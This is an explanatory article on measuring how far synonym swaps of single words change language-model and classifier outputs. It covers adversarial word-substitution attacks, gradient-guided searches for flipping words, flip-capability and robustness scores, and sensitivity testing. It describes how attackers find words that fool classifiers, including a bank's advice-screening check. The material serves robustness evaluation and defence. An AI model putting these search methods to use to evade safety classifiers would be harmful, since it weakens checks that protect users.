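# Measuring how far single words in a prompt can change a language model's output when the meaning stays the same

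## What is measured: words whose replacement changes the output

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to possible outputs. These outputs are the labels "positive" and "negative" for a model that sorts film reviews, or all the pieces of text that could come next for a model that writes answers. The output should depend on the input's meaning, but in practice it also depends on the particular words. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) gave a question-answering model a paragraph about teacher misconduct and asked "What has been the result of this publicity?" The model correctly answered "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct", but when they shortened "What has" to "What's", it answered "teacher misconduct".

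Replacing one word with a synonym in each of many inputs measures the effect shown in anecdotes like this. The result matters most where a model's output takes effect without human review. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a bank that wants a classifier to check its chatbot's replies for anything resembling financial advice before a customer sees them. If a synonym can change the classifier's output, the check is weaker than its accuracy suggests.

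Suppose a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, gives the review "The plot is thin but the cast is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive.

### Tokens, embeddings and probabilities

Before the model processes the sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer might keep "plot" whole and split "superb" into "super" and "b". BERT, a 2018 Google model that researchers often train into classifiers, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens.

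Swapping a word is a different operation from swapping a token. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both. Replacing tokens one for one kept the input the same length. Replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, could change the number of tokens, which shifted the position of every token after the swap. A one-word edit can therefore alter the model's computation at unedited positions.

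The model next looks up each token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token. Training sets these numbers, and tokens used in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. The model then computes its output probabilities from the embeddings. In the example, these are 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative, and the model predicts the label with the higher probability. The label changes only if the positive probability drops below 0.5. A synonym that lowered it to 0.55 would not change the label, even though the probability would have fallen most of the way to 0.5.

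A model that writes text works the same way, one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. A different pick early on can change the rest of the answer.

### Gradients, and who can see them

The gradient is the direction and rate at which the output changes when the numbers in an embedding change slightly. To estimate the effect of a swap, one subtracts the old token's embedding from the new one's, multiplies each difference by the matching entry of the gradient, and adds up the products. If each word of the example is one token, testing every possible single swap directly takes about 270,000 runs of the model (nine words times 30,000 tokens). *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the gradient estimate needs only one backward pass, a single computation that runs from the output back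 to the input.

The estimate is rough because it holds only for small changes, and replacing a word is a large one. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) doubt that its assumptions hold in most cases, but observe that searches relying on it usually succeed.

Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box attacks more broadly, as attacks by someone who knows everything about the system, including its training data, and gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study them. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) separates black-box models that return only an answer from those that also return probabilities.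 Probabilities make the search for effective word swaps much easier, because a fall in the original answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.70 shows that a swap is pushing the right way, while someone who sees only the answer can't detect any progress until it changes.

### Adversarial inputs in images and in text

An adversarial input is one that someone chose because it makes a model fail. The idea became prominent through image classifiers, where adding a faint pattern to a photograph can change the classifier's label even though the picture looks the same to a person. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can keep the change too small to see, which more or less guarantees that the correct label stays the same.

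A small edit to a text is not guaranteed to preserve its meaning. Nothing lies halfway between "superb" and "excellent", and the number of edited words doesn't reliably show how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not", for example, is a tiny edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Jia and Liang thought most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they left the original text alone and added distracting sentences after it. Anyone who replaces words has to establish separately that the meaning stayed the same.

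Ribeiro and colleagues call an input x′ a semantically equivalent adversary of an input x if the two have the same meaning but the model's predictions, f(x) and f(x′), differ. When measuring failures, it also helps to require that f(x) is correct, since otherwise the swap might have corrected a mistake.

A replacement can keep the correct answer the same but still change the meaning. One replacement rule that Ribeiro and colleagues found changes "is" to "was". It flipped 4% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions, including the one for "Ray Charles is legendary". The review is just as positive in the past tense, but a careful reader might not say that the two sentences mean the same. Under the stricter usage, two inputs are semantically equivalent only if such a reader would take them to mean the same and they have the same correct answer.

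### Which place in this input, or which word in the vocabulary

People who say that they are looking for the most influential word may be after either of two things.

Position sensitivity is how much the output changes when someone alters the token at one place in a particular input. Measuring it at each place shows which token matters most. In the nine-word example sentence, the natural guess is "superb". *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, using GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The experimenters blanked out the model's internal record of one prompt word that they had classed as inert, then had the model answer again. The final answer changed in 23.0% of the problems. In 13.5% a wrong answer became right, and in 4.6% a right answer became wrong. These percentages cover only the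 problems in which the experimenters had found an inert word to suppress, so they are not rates for arithmetic problems in general.

Researchers may instead have a collection of inputs and want to know which vocabulary word changes the most predictions when added. That word need not occur in any of the inputs. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that a classifier repeatedly labeled business news as technology after they inserted "online". Their table has a row for each correctly classified input and a column for each vocabulary word, with a 1 if placing the word somewhere in the input flips the prediction and a 0 otherwise. The average of a column is the word's flip capability, κ, and the share of zeros in the whole table is the classifier's single-word robustness, ρ.

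Position sensitivity and the vocabulary ranking can't be derived from each other. Each entry in the ranking records that a word changes the output in some position but not which position, so averaging entries can't recover the sensitive places in a given sentence. Knowing that the classifier relies on "superb" in one review also doesn't help predict what "online" does to a thousand news stories. Someone trying to understand one odd answer needs position sensitivity. An attacker who wants a few reliable words to try everywhere needs the vocabulary ranking, as does the engineer who has to stop that attacker.

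### Influence is not a fault

Both quantities share a complication. A word that carries the meaning should affect the output. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, give the example of "this was a good movie": if "bad" replaces "good", the classifier ought to change its label. The fault lies in a change that a synonym causes. In the example sentence, the possible outcomes of replacing "superb" are these:

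| Replacement for "superb" | The label flips to negative | The label stays positive |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" (meaning kept) | Vulnerability | Correct behaviour |
| "dreadful" (meaning reversed) | Correct behaviour | Overstability |

Jia and Liang use "overstability" for a model's failure to change its output when the meaning of the input changes, and "oversensitivity" for the opposite weakness. They tested sixteen reading-comprehension models on paragraphs with added sentences that shared many words with the question but did not answer it, and the average score fell from 75% to 36%. Synonym tests cannot detect overstability, because a model that gave the same output for every input would pass them all.

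Xu and colleagues count flips in their table whether or not the replacement preserved the meaning, so "dreadful" will have a high κ for any working sentiment classifier. A high κ for "online" in business news is more suspicious, though an editor might argue that a story about online retail is partly about technology.

Chan and colleagues measured how badly GPT-2, an early text-writing model, predicted a passage, using negative log-likelihood, a score that rises as the model gives lower probability to the text. The score was 3.92 on clean text, 4.81 when they replaced 5% of the tokens at random, and 4.21 when they replaced tokens with synonyms at the same rate. By this rough comparison, synonyms raised the score about a third as much as random replacements did. Some of the increase from synonyms may not reflect a fault in the model, since dictionary synonyms are often rarer words and so harder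 to predict.

Replacing a word with a synonym can change the output even when the word should have no influence on it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions, though neither word expresses any sentiment. Ranking words by influence and testing synonyms for only the top few often works, but it misses any failure caused by replacing a lower-ranked word.

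### From spam filters to general-purpose models

NIST dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and gradient-based ones against neural networks to 2013. HotFlip brought gradient-guided token swaps to text classifiers, mostly altering single characters. When Ebrahimi and colleagues restricted it to words of similar meaning, they obtained only 41 adversarial sentences, from 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues followed with their semantically equivalent rules in 2018. Several synonym attacks on BERT classifiers appeared between 2019 and 2021, and they did much more damage. According to MIT News, one of them, TextFooler, cut models' accuracy from over 90% to under 20% by changing a tenth of the words. Much of the difference from HotFlip's 2% is probably due to looser rules about how many words may change and what counts as a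 synonym. Xu and colleagues later examined the output of three such attacks and found that the share of successes needing only one changed word ranged from 17% for TextFooler on news stories to about two thirds for the other two attacks on film reviews.

More recent tests cover general-purpose models. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of them on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, while rearranging syntax lowered it by 1.6. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Under the most damaging word-level change, a category that covers typos and altered spacing, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points and GPT-5 lost 9.3. Under the most damaging paraphrase, they lost 0.4 and 5.7.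 GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting.

These figures show that the sensitivity persisted at larger scale. They do not measure the effect of one synonym, because some of the edits were typos and Kostić and colleagues replaced words throughout each question and its answer options. In one item, the correct option was "Hierarchy of needs", the psychologist Abraham Maslow's own term, and it became "Ladder of necessities", which is not an established term. A wrong answer to the altered question is therefore not clearly a failure to handle a synonym.

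### The steps of a full measurement

Roth and colleagues describe any attack of this type by four components: a goal, a set of permitted transformations, a search method, and constraints on what counts as a valid result. A measurement needs all four, together with a fair choice of inputs and a check by human readers. In order:

1. Choose the model, the task and a sample of inputs, and keep the inputs that the model gets right. If its answers vary from run to run, repeat the unaltered inputs to see how often they change by themselves.
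2. Choose the score. It may be a flipped label, a fall in the probability of the correct answer, or a different final answer at the end of a chain of reasoning.
3. Find the places in each input where the output is most sensitive, for instance by removing one word at a time from "The plot is thin but the cast is superb" and recording how far the probability moves from 0.90.
4. Generate substitutes for the words at those places, such as "excellent" for "superb".
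5. Discard the substitutes that change the meaning or break the grammar, using automatic filters.
6. Run the model on the remaining versions and record every score, including those of the swaps that did nothing.
7. Show the apparent failures to human readers, who judge whether the meaning and the correct answer survived. The share they accept is the validity rate.
8. Report the attack success rate, which is the share of the initially correct inputs for which the search found an adversarial version, next to the validity rate and the number of model runs that the search used.

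## Choosing a score for vulnerability

A score condenses many runs of a model into one number, and testers choose among several because they want to know different things:

| What the tester wants to know | Score | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| On how many inputs does a given search succeed? | Attack success rate | The model's outputs and a search on every input |
| Which vocabulary words flip the most predictions? | Flip capability, κ | A classifier, labelled inputs and, in practice, gradients |
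| How often does a vocabulary word fail to flip an input? | Single-word robustness, ρ | The same as for κ |
| How close did a swap come to changing the label? | Fall in the correct label's probability | Output probabilities |
| How far does one word shift a written answer? | Distance between two sets of answers | Many answers for every word |

Researchers mostly use the fall in probability, of which deletion scores are one form, to guide searches. Each of the other scores can be reported as a measurement result.

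### Attack success rate

Before computing an attack success rate, the tester has to decide what counts as a success. Xu and colleagues required the altered sentence to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. They used a program that turns each whole sentence into one list of numbers, called an embedding. Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when the directions are identical.

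The rate depends on the search as much as on the model. Xu and colleagues ran four attacks on the same BERT news classifier and also counted the successes that needed only one changed word:

| Attack | Success rate, any number of words | Success rate, one word |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 19.3% | 6.9% |
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 11.1% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 32.6% |
| SP-Attack (their own, always one word) | 82.7% | 82.7% |

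Testing only BAE with a one-word limit would have made this classifier look fairly safe. The rate can understate a weakness, because a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial version exists. It can also overstate one if the similarity threshold lets through sentences whose meaning has changed.

Results for image classifiers are also hard to compare. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that some studies report the success rate at a fixed perturbation size, while others report the median size an attack needed. Plotting the model's accuracy against the permitted size gives a fuller picture, but the area under that curve depends on the model's accuracy before the attack. For text, the permitted size would be a number of changed words or a similarity threshold. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions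 about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that aren't comparable. Studies should therefore report the dataset, search method, word limit and similarity threshold with each success rate.

Even with all of these fixed, the success rate doesn't show how many words work, because it records only whether any word flipped each input. Suppose two classifiers share a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and a tester tries them on the same 100 inputs. Each input has exactly one word that flips the first classifier's output and 500 that flip the second's. A thorough search gives both a success rate of 100%, although an attacker would break the second far faster, and ordinary writers would flip its output by accident far more often.

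### κ, ρ and how they are related

Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Expert Systems* in July 2025, designed κ and ρ to capture this difference. In their table of inputs and vocabulary words, write A(i, j) for the entry in row i and column j, which is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. With n correctly classified inputs and V vocabulary words, the two scores are:

κ(j) = [A(1, j) + A(2, j) + … + A(n, j)] / n

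ρ = 1 − (sum of all entries) / (n × V)

The sum of all entries is also the sum of the column totals, and the total of column j is n × κ(j). Substituting this makes n cancel, which leaves the theorem that Xu and colleagues prove:

ρ = 1 − [κ(1) + κ(2) + … + κ(V)] / V

ρ is 1 minus the average κ. The first of the two imaginary classifiers has a ρ of 99.9%, because one word in a thousand flips each input, and the second has a ρ of 50%.

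Because ρ is an average, it doesn't show how flips are spread across words, as the separate κ values do. The first classifier's 100 flips might all come from one word with a κ of 100%, or from 100 different words with a κ of 1% each. In both cases ρ is 99.9%. An engineer can investigate one bad word in an afternoon but would have no obvious place to start with 100 weak ones.

A model's ρ can improve while attacks on it succeed more often. Xu and colleagues gave distilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, extra training on film reviews with randomly swapped words. Its ρ on test reviews improved from 72.7% to 78.1%, but SP-Attack's success rate against it also rose, from 73.2% to 92.2%. This can happen because ρ covers the whole vocabulary, while SP-Attack tries only the 50 words with the highest κ and keeps only results that pass its similarity check.

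The estimated ρ also depends on which inputs fill the rows. For the BERT film-review classifier, it was 86.4% on reviews from the training data and 77.2% on reviews the classifier had not seen. The lower figure is more useful because users will send new reviews.

### Estimating κ without trying every word

Xu and colleagues left out punctuation and word fragments, which cut BERT's vocabulary from about 30,000 tokens to about 20,000 words. Even so, a news item of average length (43 words) has 860,000 possible single-word replacements. Their algorithm tests a small part of these, chosen with the help of gradients:

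1. Make one copy of the input for each word, and in each copy replace that word with the mask token, a blank that BERT learned to fill in during its original training. "The plot is thin but the cast is superb" yields nine copies.
2. Run the classifier forward and backward on each copy. This gives the logarithm of the correct label's probability, and the gradient of that number with respect to the blank's embedding.
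3. Estimate the effect of putting each vocabulary word in each blank from the gradient and the difference between the two embeddings, and add it to the logarithm from step 2. One gradient covers every word for that position.
4. Sort all the replacements so that those with the lowest estimated probability for the correct label come first. Run the classifier on the actual sentences in that order, record the flips, and stop after m failures in a row.
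5. Sort the vocabulary by how many inputs with the same correct label each word has already flipped. Test each word at its most promising position only, and again stop after m failures in a row.

The usual value of m was 512. On film reviews, the whole procedure ran the classifier 12,242 times per sentence, about 2% of the runs that an exhaustive test of a 32-word review would need.

Every flip the algorithm records is real, because the algorithm ran the classifier on that sentence. It counts any flip it missed as a zero, so it can underestimate κ and overestimate ρ but never the reverse. For the BERT classifiers, the estimated ρ was 91.5% on news and 86.4% on film reviews, while exhaustive testing gave 90.9% and 83.8%. These gaps are small relative to ρ but larger relative to the number of flips. On film reviews, the algorithm found an average κ of 13.6% when the true average was 16.2%,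 so it missed about a sixth of all the flips.

Xu and colleagues also tried taking the gradient from the original sentence, without the blanks, but this gave a less accurate ρ for the same computing time. A likely reason is that the gradient at "superb" depends on the word itself, while the gradient at a blank depends only on the rest of the sentence.

### What the exhaustive measurement found

On one graphics processor, the exhaustive test took 197 hours for news and 115 hours for film reviews. At the reported 720 and 415 seconds per sentence, those times cover roughly a thousand inputs from each dataset.

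Ninety-five percent of the words in the vocabulary flipped at least 6.5% of the news items and at least 12.4% of the reviews. The top 0.1% could change "as much as" 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews. The 38.7% can't be a maximum, because the same paper gives "Linux" a κ of 49% on news. It is more likely the minimum for that group.

The news classifier's ρ of 90.9% means that, on average, 9.1% of words can each change the label of a correctly labelled news story when put in the right place. That is about 2,700 of the 30,000 words, or about 1,800 if one counts only the 20,000 whole words.

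Chandler describes the result differently, writing that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. The table rules this out. The average word already flips 9.1% of news items, so even if 0.1% of the words flipped every item, they would supply only about 1% of the flips. Xu and colleagues found that each of the strongest words can flip a large share of the inputs. This is a reason to search among those words first, but it doesn't mean that fixing thirty words would remove half of the problem.

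Much of the damage that ordinary words do may come from removing the words they replace, since this test puts a word into a sentence by taking another one out. If "table" replaces "superb" in the example review, the classifier loses its main evidence that the review is positive, and nearly any other replacement would have the same effect. An input that relies on one word would then have a 1 in almost every column, which would help explain why 95% of words have a κ above 6.5%. Values far above 6.5%, like the one for "Linux", are better evidence about a particular word.

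Neither κ nor ρ requires a replacement to preserve the sentence's meaning or even its grammar. Most of the ten strongest words for film reviews were negative, such as "never", which often should change the label. For news, seven of the ten were about technology. These are stronger evidence of a fault, because one mention of Linux doesn't turn a sports report into technology news. Xu and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned a superficial association.

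For the same reason, a ρ of 100% would be a bad sign. It would mean the classifier kept its prediction even when a word like "dreadful" replaced "superb", which is overstability. The ideal value is below 100%, but nobody knows what it is for a given task, so 1 − ρ is not an error rate. ρ is useful for comparing classifiers on the same data, and κ is useful for listing suspicious words, which then need testing in substitutions that preserve the sentence's meaning.

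### Why one answer is not enough

κ and ρ presuppose a fixed set of labels and a classifier that gives the same label every time. A model that writes its answers usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness enters. At 0 the model is supposed to pick the most probable token every time.

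Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem in 80% of its attempts, and a tester replaces a word in the prompt with a synonym that doesn't affect this rate. Even if the first answer was right, the second will be wrong one time in five, and the tester will then record a vulnerability that does not exist. This becomes more likely as the tester tries more synonyms. With ten harmless synonyms and one answer for each, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer is 89%. An attack success rate based on single answers would then mostly measure the model's ordinary unreliability.

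Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports results from repeated runs of identical prompts at temperature 0. The average share of distinct outputs was about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. With altered prompts, the shares were 0.57 and 0.27. The alterations clearly increased the variation, but without the repeated runs, a tester would have attributed all of it to them. The outputs for identical prompts also shared most of their words, so many of the differences may not have changed the answer.

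Some of this noise comes from the hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across graphics processors and batch sizes (how many prompts the machine handles together) and found that the probabilities shift enough to change the text at temperatures above 0. The effect was smaller for models whose probabilities lie close to 0 or 1, and for models that write short answers, because short answers have fewer tokens that can change.

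A benchmark's sensitivity figure can also include this noise. Romanou and colleagues show how to split the variation in scores into the difficulty of the items, the effect of rewording them, and the noise between runs. Their main analysis counts the noise as part of the rewording effect, so they call that part an upper bound. In their derivation the noise disappears at temperature 0, but the results for GPT-4o mini suggest that some models still have noise at that setting.

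Variation across rewordings can itself serve as a vulnerability score, but comparing it between prompts makes most sense when their average performance is similar. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations by the short word sequences they contain and found that prompts with better average performance were also more stable when their style changed. This may be partly because scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

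### Comparing two sets of answers

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a score that allows for this randomness. Its method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, needs only black-box access. It treats each word, number or punctuation mark as a token, swaps it for a near neighbour, and compares a set of answers from before the swap with a set from after it.

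One of their prompts describes a senior executive accused of insider trading. For "defendant", GPT-4 supplied "accused", "respondent" and "litigant" as neighbours. The method samples 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to the prompt with "accused", at temperature 1 and up to 256 tokens each. A separate model turns every answer into an embedding. The distance between two answers is then 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and three averages go into the score:

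E = 2A − B − C

Here A is the average distance between an original answer and an altered-prompt answer, B is the average distance between two original answers, and C is the average distance between two altered-prompt answers. If the swap has no effect, answers from different sets are about as far apart as answers from the same set, and E is close to 0. If A is 0.13 and B and C are both 0.10, E is 0.06.

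Implementations should follow the code in the paper's appendix, which uses cosine distance. The printed formula defines the three averages with similarities instead of distances, which reverses the sign of E. In the example, the similarities would be 0.87, 0.90 and 0.90, giving E = −0.06. The significance test is for unusually large values of E, so the printed formula would make the words that matter most look the least significant.

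A smaller problem with the baseline is that both the definition and the code include each answer's distance to itself, which is always 0. With 40 answers, this makes B and C 2.5% too low, so E tends to be slightly positive even when nothing has changed (about 0.005 if answers typically lie 0.10 apart). The significance test is still fair because its comparison values include the same zeros, but raw scores from different sample sizes aren't comparable.

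Cosine distance also limits E to detecting differences between averages. E equals the squared distance between the average embeddings of the two sets of answers, after each embedding is scaled to length 1. A swap that pushed half of the answers towards conviction and the other half towards acquittal could leave the average unchanged, and E would miss it. Rauba and colleagues also tried straight-line distance, which responds to such a split, and found that it ranked the words similarly on their prompts.

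To judge whether an E of 0.06 could be due to chance, the method pools the 80 answers, shuffles them, splits them into two new sets of 40 and computes E again. It repeats this 500 times, which requires no new answers from the model. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an E at least as large as the observed one, so if 10 of the 500 reach 0.06, the p-value is 0.02.

A large E does not prove a fault, because the neighbours are not always synonyms. The list for "trading" includes "market manipulation", which is a different accusation, and the list for "his" includes "her". The method measures sensitivity at each position but does not check whether the answers are correct, so someone still has to decide whether the model should have been sensitive there.

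### How far to trust the significance test

In a second paper, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) apply the same idea to any change in a prompt. They put a role such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question, and expected medical roles to make no difference and roles like comedian or child to make a large one. With GPT-4, none of the medical roles had a significant effect. But "Act as a child" had none either, and replacing a word with a synonym is usually a much smaller change, so a word may still matter even if the test finds no significant effect from replacing it.

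Whether a role had a significant effect also depended on choices unrelated to the model being tested. Two of eight roles had significant effects with the paper's usual measure of the difference between sets, but all eight did with the energy distance (E, defined above), including "Act as a doctor". The program that produced the embeddings also affected the count. Three roles were significant with one program, and all eight were with each of the other three. The order of the roles varied less, and "child" produced the largest shift with all four programs.

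Adding any words to a prompt almost certainly changes the output probabilities a little, so a sensitive enough test will give a significant result for every role and every synonym. The size of E is more informative than significance. In the energy-distance comparison, E was 0.01 for "doctor" and 0.14 for "child".

Rankings of words within a prompt look less reliable. Rauba and colleagues compared how seven models ranked the words of a prompt by sensitivity. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and at most 0.44 for any pair. The models may depend on different words, but noise would also produce low correlations, and in the clinical example none of the five highest-ranked words had a significant effect. Ranking the words twice with the same model, from fresh answers each time, would show how much of the disagreement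 is noise.

### The cost of testing every word

The insider-trading prompt has 32 words. A full analysis tries three neighbours for each word and samples 40 answers for each swap, plus 40 for the original prompt. That makes 3,880 answers, or up to a million tokens of output. The algorithm as printed samples the original prompt again for every swap, which nearly doubles the number of answers. Embedding the answers adds little to the cost. Rauba and colleagues estimate that 50,000 altered prompts cost between $2 and $13 at January 2025 prices.

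If a task has a checkable final answer, a tester can skip the embeddings and compare the share of correct answers before and after the word swap. With only 40 answers, however, that share has a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points either way. A test needs about 1,250 answers to each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 70%.

Testing many words also raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a tester tries one synonym for each of the 32 words, none of them has any effect, and the tester treats a p-value below 0.05 as significant. On average, 1.6 words will appear significant by chance, and the probability that at least one does is about 81% if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

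The corrected threshold requires at least 639 shuffles, which cost almost nothing. The second paper by Rauba and colleagues adds 1 to both the count of extreme shuffles and the total, so a p-value can never be 0. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.0020, and no word could pass the corrected threshold however strong its effect. The stricter threshold also makes real effects harder to detect. By Rauba and colleagues' approximation, keeping the same chance of finding them takes about twice as many answers per version, and those extra answers cost money.

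Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis does not apply this correction. It averages the p-values of a word's neighbours, which causes a different error. If three synonyms have p-values of 0.001, 0.60 and 0.70, the average is 0.43, which hides the one synonym that changed the answers. Someone looking for adversarial inputs needs to find that synonym, and should keep the p-values separate and correct them for the number of synonyms tested.

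Testing in two rounds usually requires fewer answers. The tester first ranks all the words from a modest number of answers, then draws a larger, fresh set for the top few and corrects for multiple comparisons among only those words. The second set has to be fresh because words reach the top of a noisy ranking partly by luck.

A tester who knows in advance which changes should matter can score both kinds of error together. Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on heart disease and made two types of edit to the patient's description. Some, such as a different name, should have left the advice unchanged, and others, such as a new cholesterol level that moved the patient into another risk group, should have changed it. They counted how often the test detected a change for each type of edit. The best model depended on how many false alarms they allowed. It was Phi-3 when at most 1% of the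 irrelevant edits could register as a change, and Mistral-7B when the limit was 5%.

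## Finding the tokens that most affect the output

Trying every synonym of every word in a long prompt takes many model runs, so testers usually rank the words first and start with those that affect the output most. The simplest way to rank them is to remove each word in turn and run the model again.

### Deleting one word at a time

The deletion score of word i is

d(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

where f is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. The classifier from the earlier example gave "The plot is thin but the cast is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. With invented numbers, four of the nine deletions might give these results:

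| Word removed | Positive probability | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| "cast" | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| "but" | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "thin" | 0.97 | −0.07 |

The label flips only when "superb" is removed. "Thin" has a negative score because it is evidence against the positive label, but it should stay on the list because a harsher synonym such as "flimsy" could lower the probability. In order of absolute score, the words are "superb", "cast", "thin" and "but".

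That order depends on the scale. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) compute deletion scores in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1. In log-odds (base 2), "thin" scores −1.85 and "cast" 1.81, so they swap places in the order. Testers should choose the scale before they see the results.

Deleting single tokens can also mislead. If the tokenizer splits "superb" into "super" and "b", removing only the "b" leaves another word of praise, and the score will be close to 0. Deleting whole words is safer.

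Deletion also gives low scores to words that duplicate each other. In "a superb, brilliant film", either adjective may be enough for a positive label, so removing one changes almost nothing and both score about 0. Those scores are roughly right for someone who will replace only one word, but too low for someone who may replace both.

Four other methods are common. They differ in the access they need and in how often they run the model:

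| Method | Score of token i | Access | Model runs for n tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Fall in f when i is removed | Output probabilities | n + 1 |
| Masking | Fall in f when a blank replaces i | Output probabilities | n + 1 |
| Gradient size | Length of the gradient at i's embedding | Model internals | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attention | Average attention weight from the last token to i | Model internals | 1 |
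| Shapley value | Average change in f from adding i to subsets of the other tokens | Output probabilities | 2ⁿ, or a sample |

### Masking

Masking keeps the input the same length, so the later tokens keep their positions. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) uses it to decide which words to attack first. The method replaces each word with the token that BERT uses for unknown words and subtracts the new probability of the correct label from the old one:

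m(i) = f(x) − f(x with i blanked)

A token's importance score depends on how the token is removed. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing random tokens from inputs by how much accuracy classifiers lose. Accuracy fell least when tokens were replaced with BERT's mask token or when the model was stopped from attending to them. In one setting, deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than the best method did. In another, setting their embeddings to zero lowered it by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. The same tokens were removed each time, so these differences come from the method of removal.

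Most models that write text were trained without a mask token. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that masking makes such models produce degenerate outputs, and instead deletes words or replaces them with others.

### Gradient size

The gradient at a token's embedding has one number for each entry of the embedding. The usual score is the length of this list, the square root of the sum of its squares:

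g(i) = ‖∇ log f‖ at the embedding of i

A single pair of passes scores every token, however long the prompt.

A large score means that some small change to the embedding would affect the output a lot. A real word may not lie in the direction of that change, so gradient-guided replacement also uses the gradient's direction. A variant called input-times-gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes another variant that averages gradients at several points between a neutral baseline and the input. This makes the score less dependent on the exact starting point but takes more computation. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, used 30 such points for a related method, integrated gradients.

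Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use gradient size to limit how much a rewording can change the output. Let h₀ and h₁ be the lists of numbers with which a model represents two prompts of the same meaning at one of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. The gradient estimate described earlier for word swaps also gives the approximate change in the next token's log-probability, with h₁ − h₀ in place of the difference between embeddings. Its size can't exceed the length of the gradient times the length of h₁ − h₀, so

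|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Suppose the gradient has length 0.02 and a synonym moves the representation by 5. The log-probability can then change by at most 0.1, so a probability of 0.90 can't fall below about 0.81. If the synonym moves the representation by 70, the limit is 1.4, and the probability can fall to about 0.22.

In Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Gradients shrank across the layers, but the product of gradient and distance still rose. Liu and Chu conclude that the models do not cluster equivalent prompts the way an image classifier clusters pictures of the same class. Within each model family, models with a higher average limit also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

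The limit is uncertain because the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a distance of 70 may be far too large. A high limit also allows a large change but does not make one likely.

Liu and Chu then replaced one token of the prompt's template, the fixed wording around each question, with a synonym. In Pythia-1B, a swap in the second half of the template changed the model's internal representation more than one in the first half. The two halves had about the same effect in Llama 3.2 3B, and the first half had a larger effect in Qwen1.5-4B. The first half's relative effect grew with model size in the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, but not in GPT-2 or Pythia. These results concern internal representations in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and don't show that an early synonym changes more answers. Liu and Chu made only three variants for each half, so the choice of words may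 explain some of the difference.

### Attention weights

To compute the representation at one position, a model combines information from other positions in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. It does this many times in parallel in every layer. A tester can rank tokens by averaging the weights from the last token to each earlier one. This requires only one run of the model.

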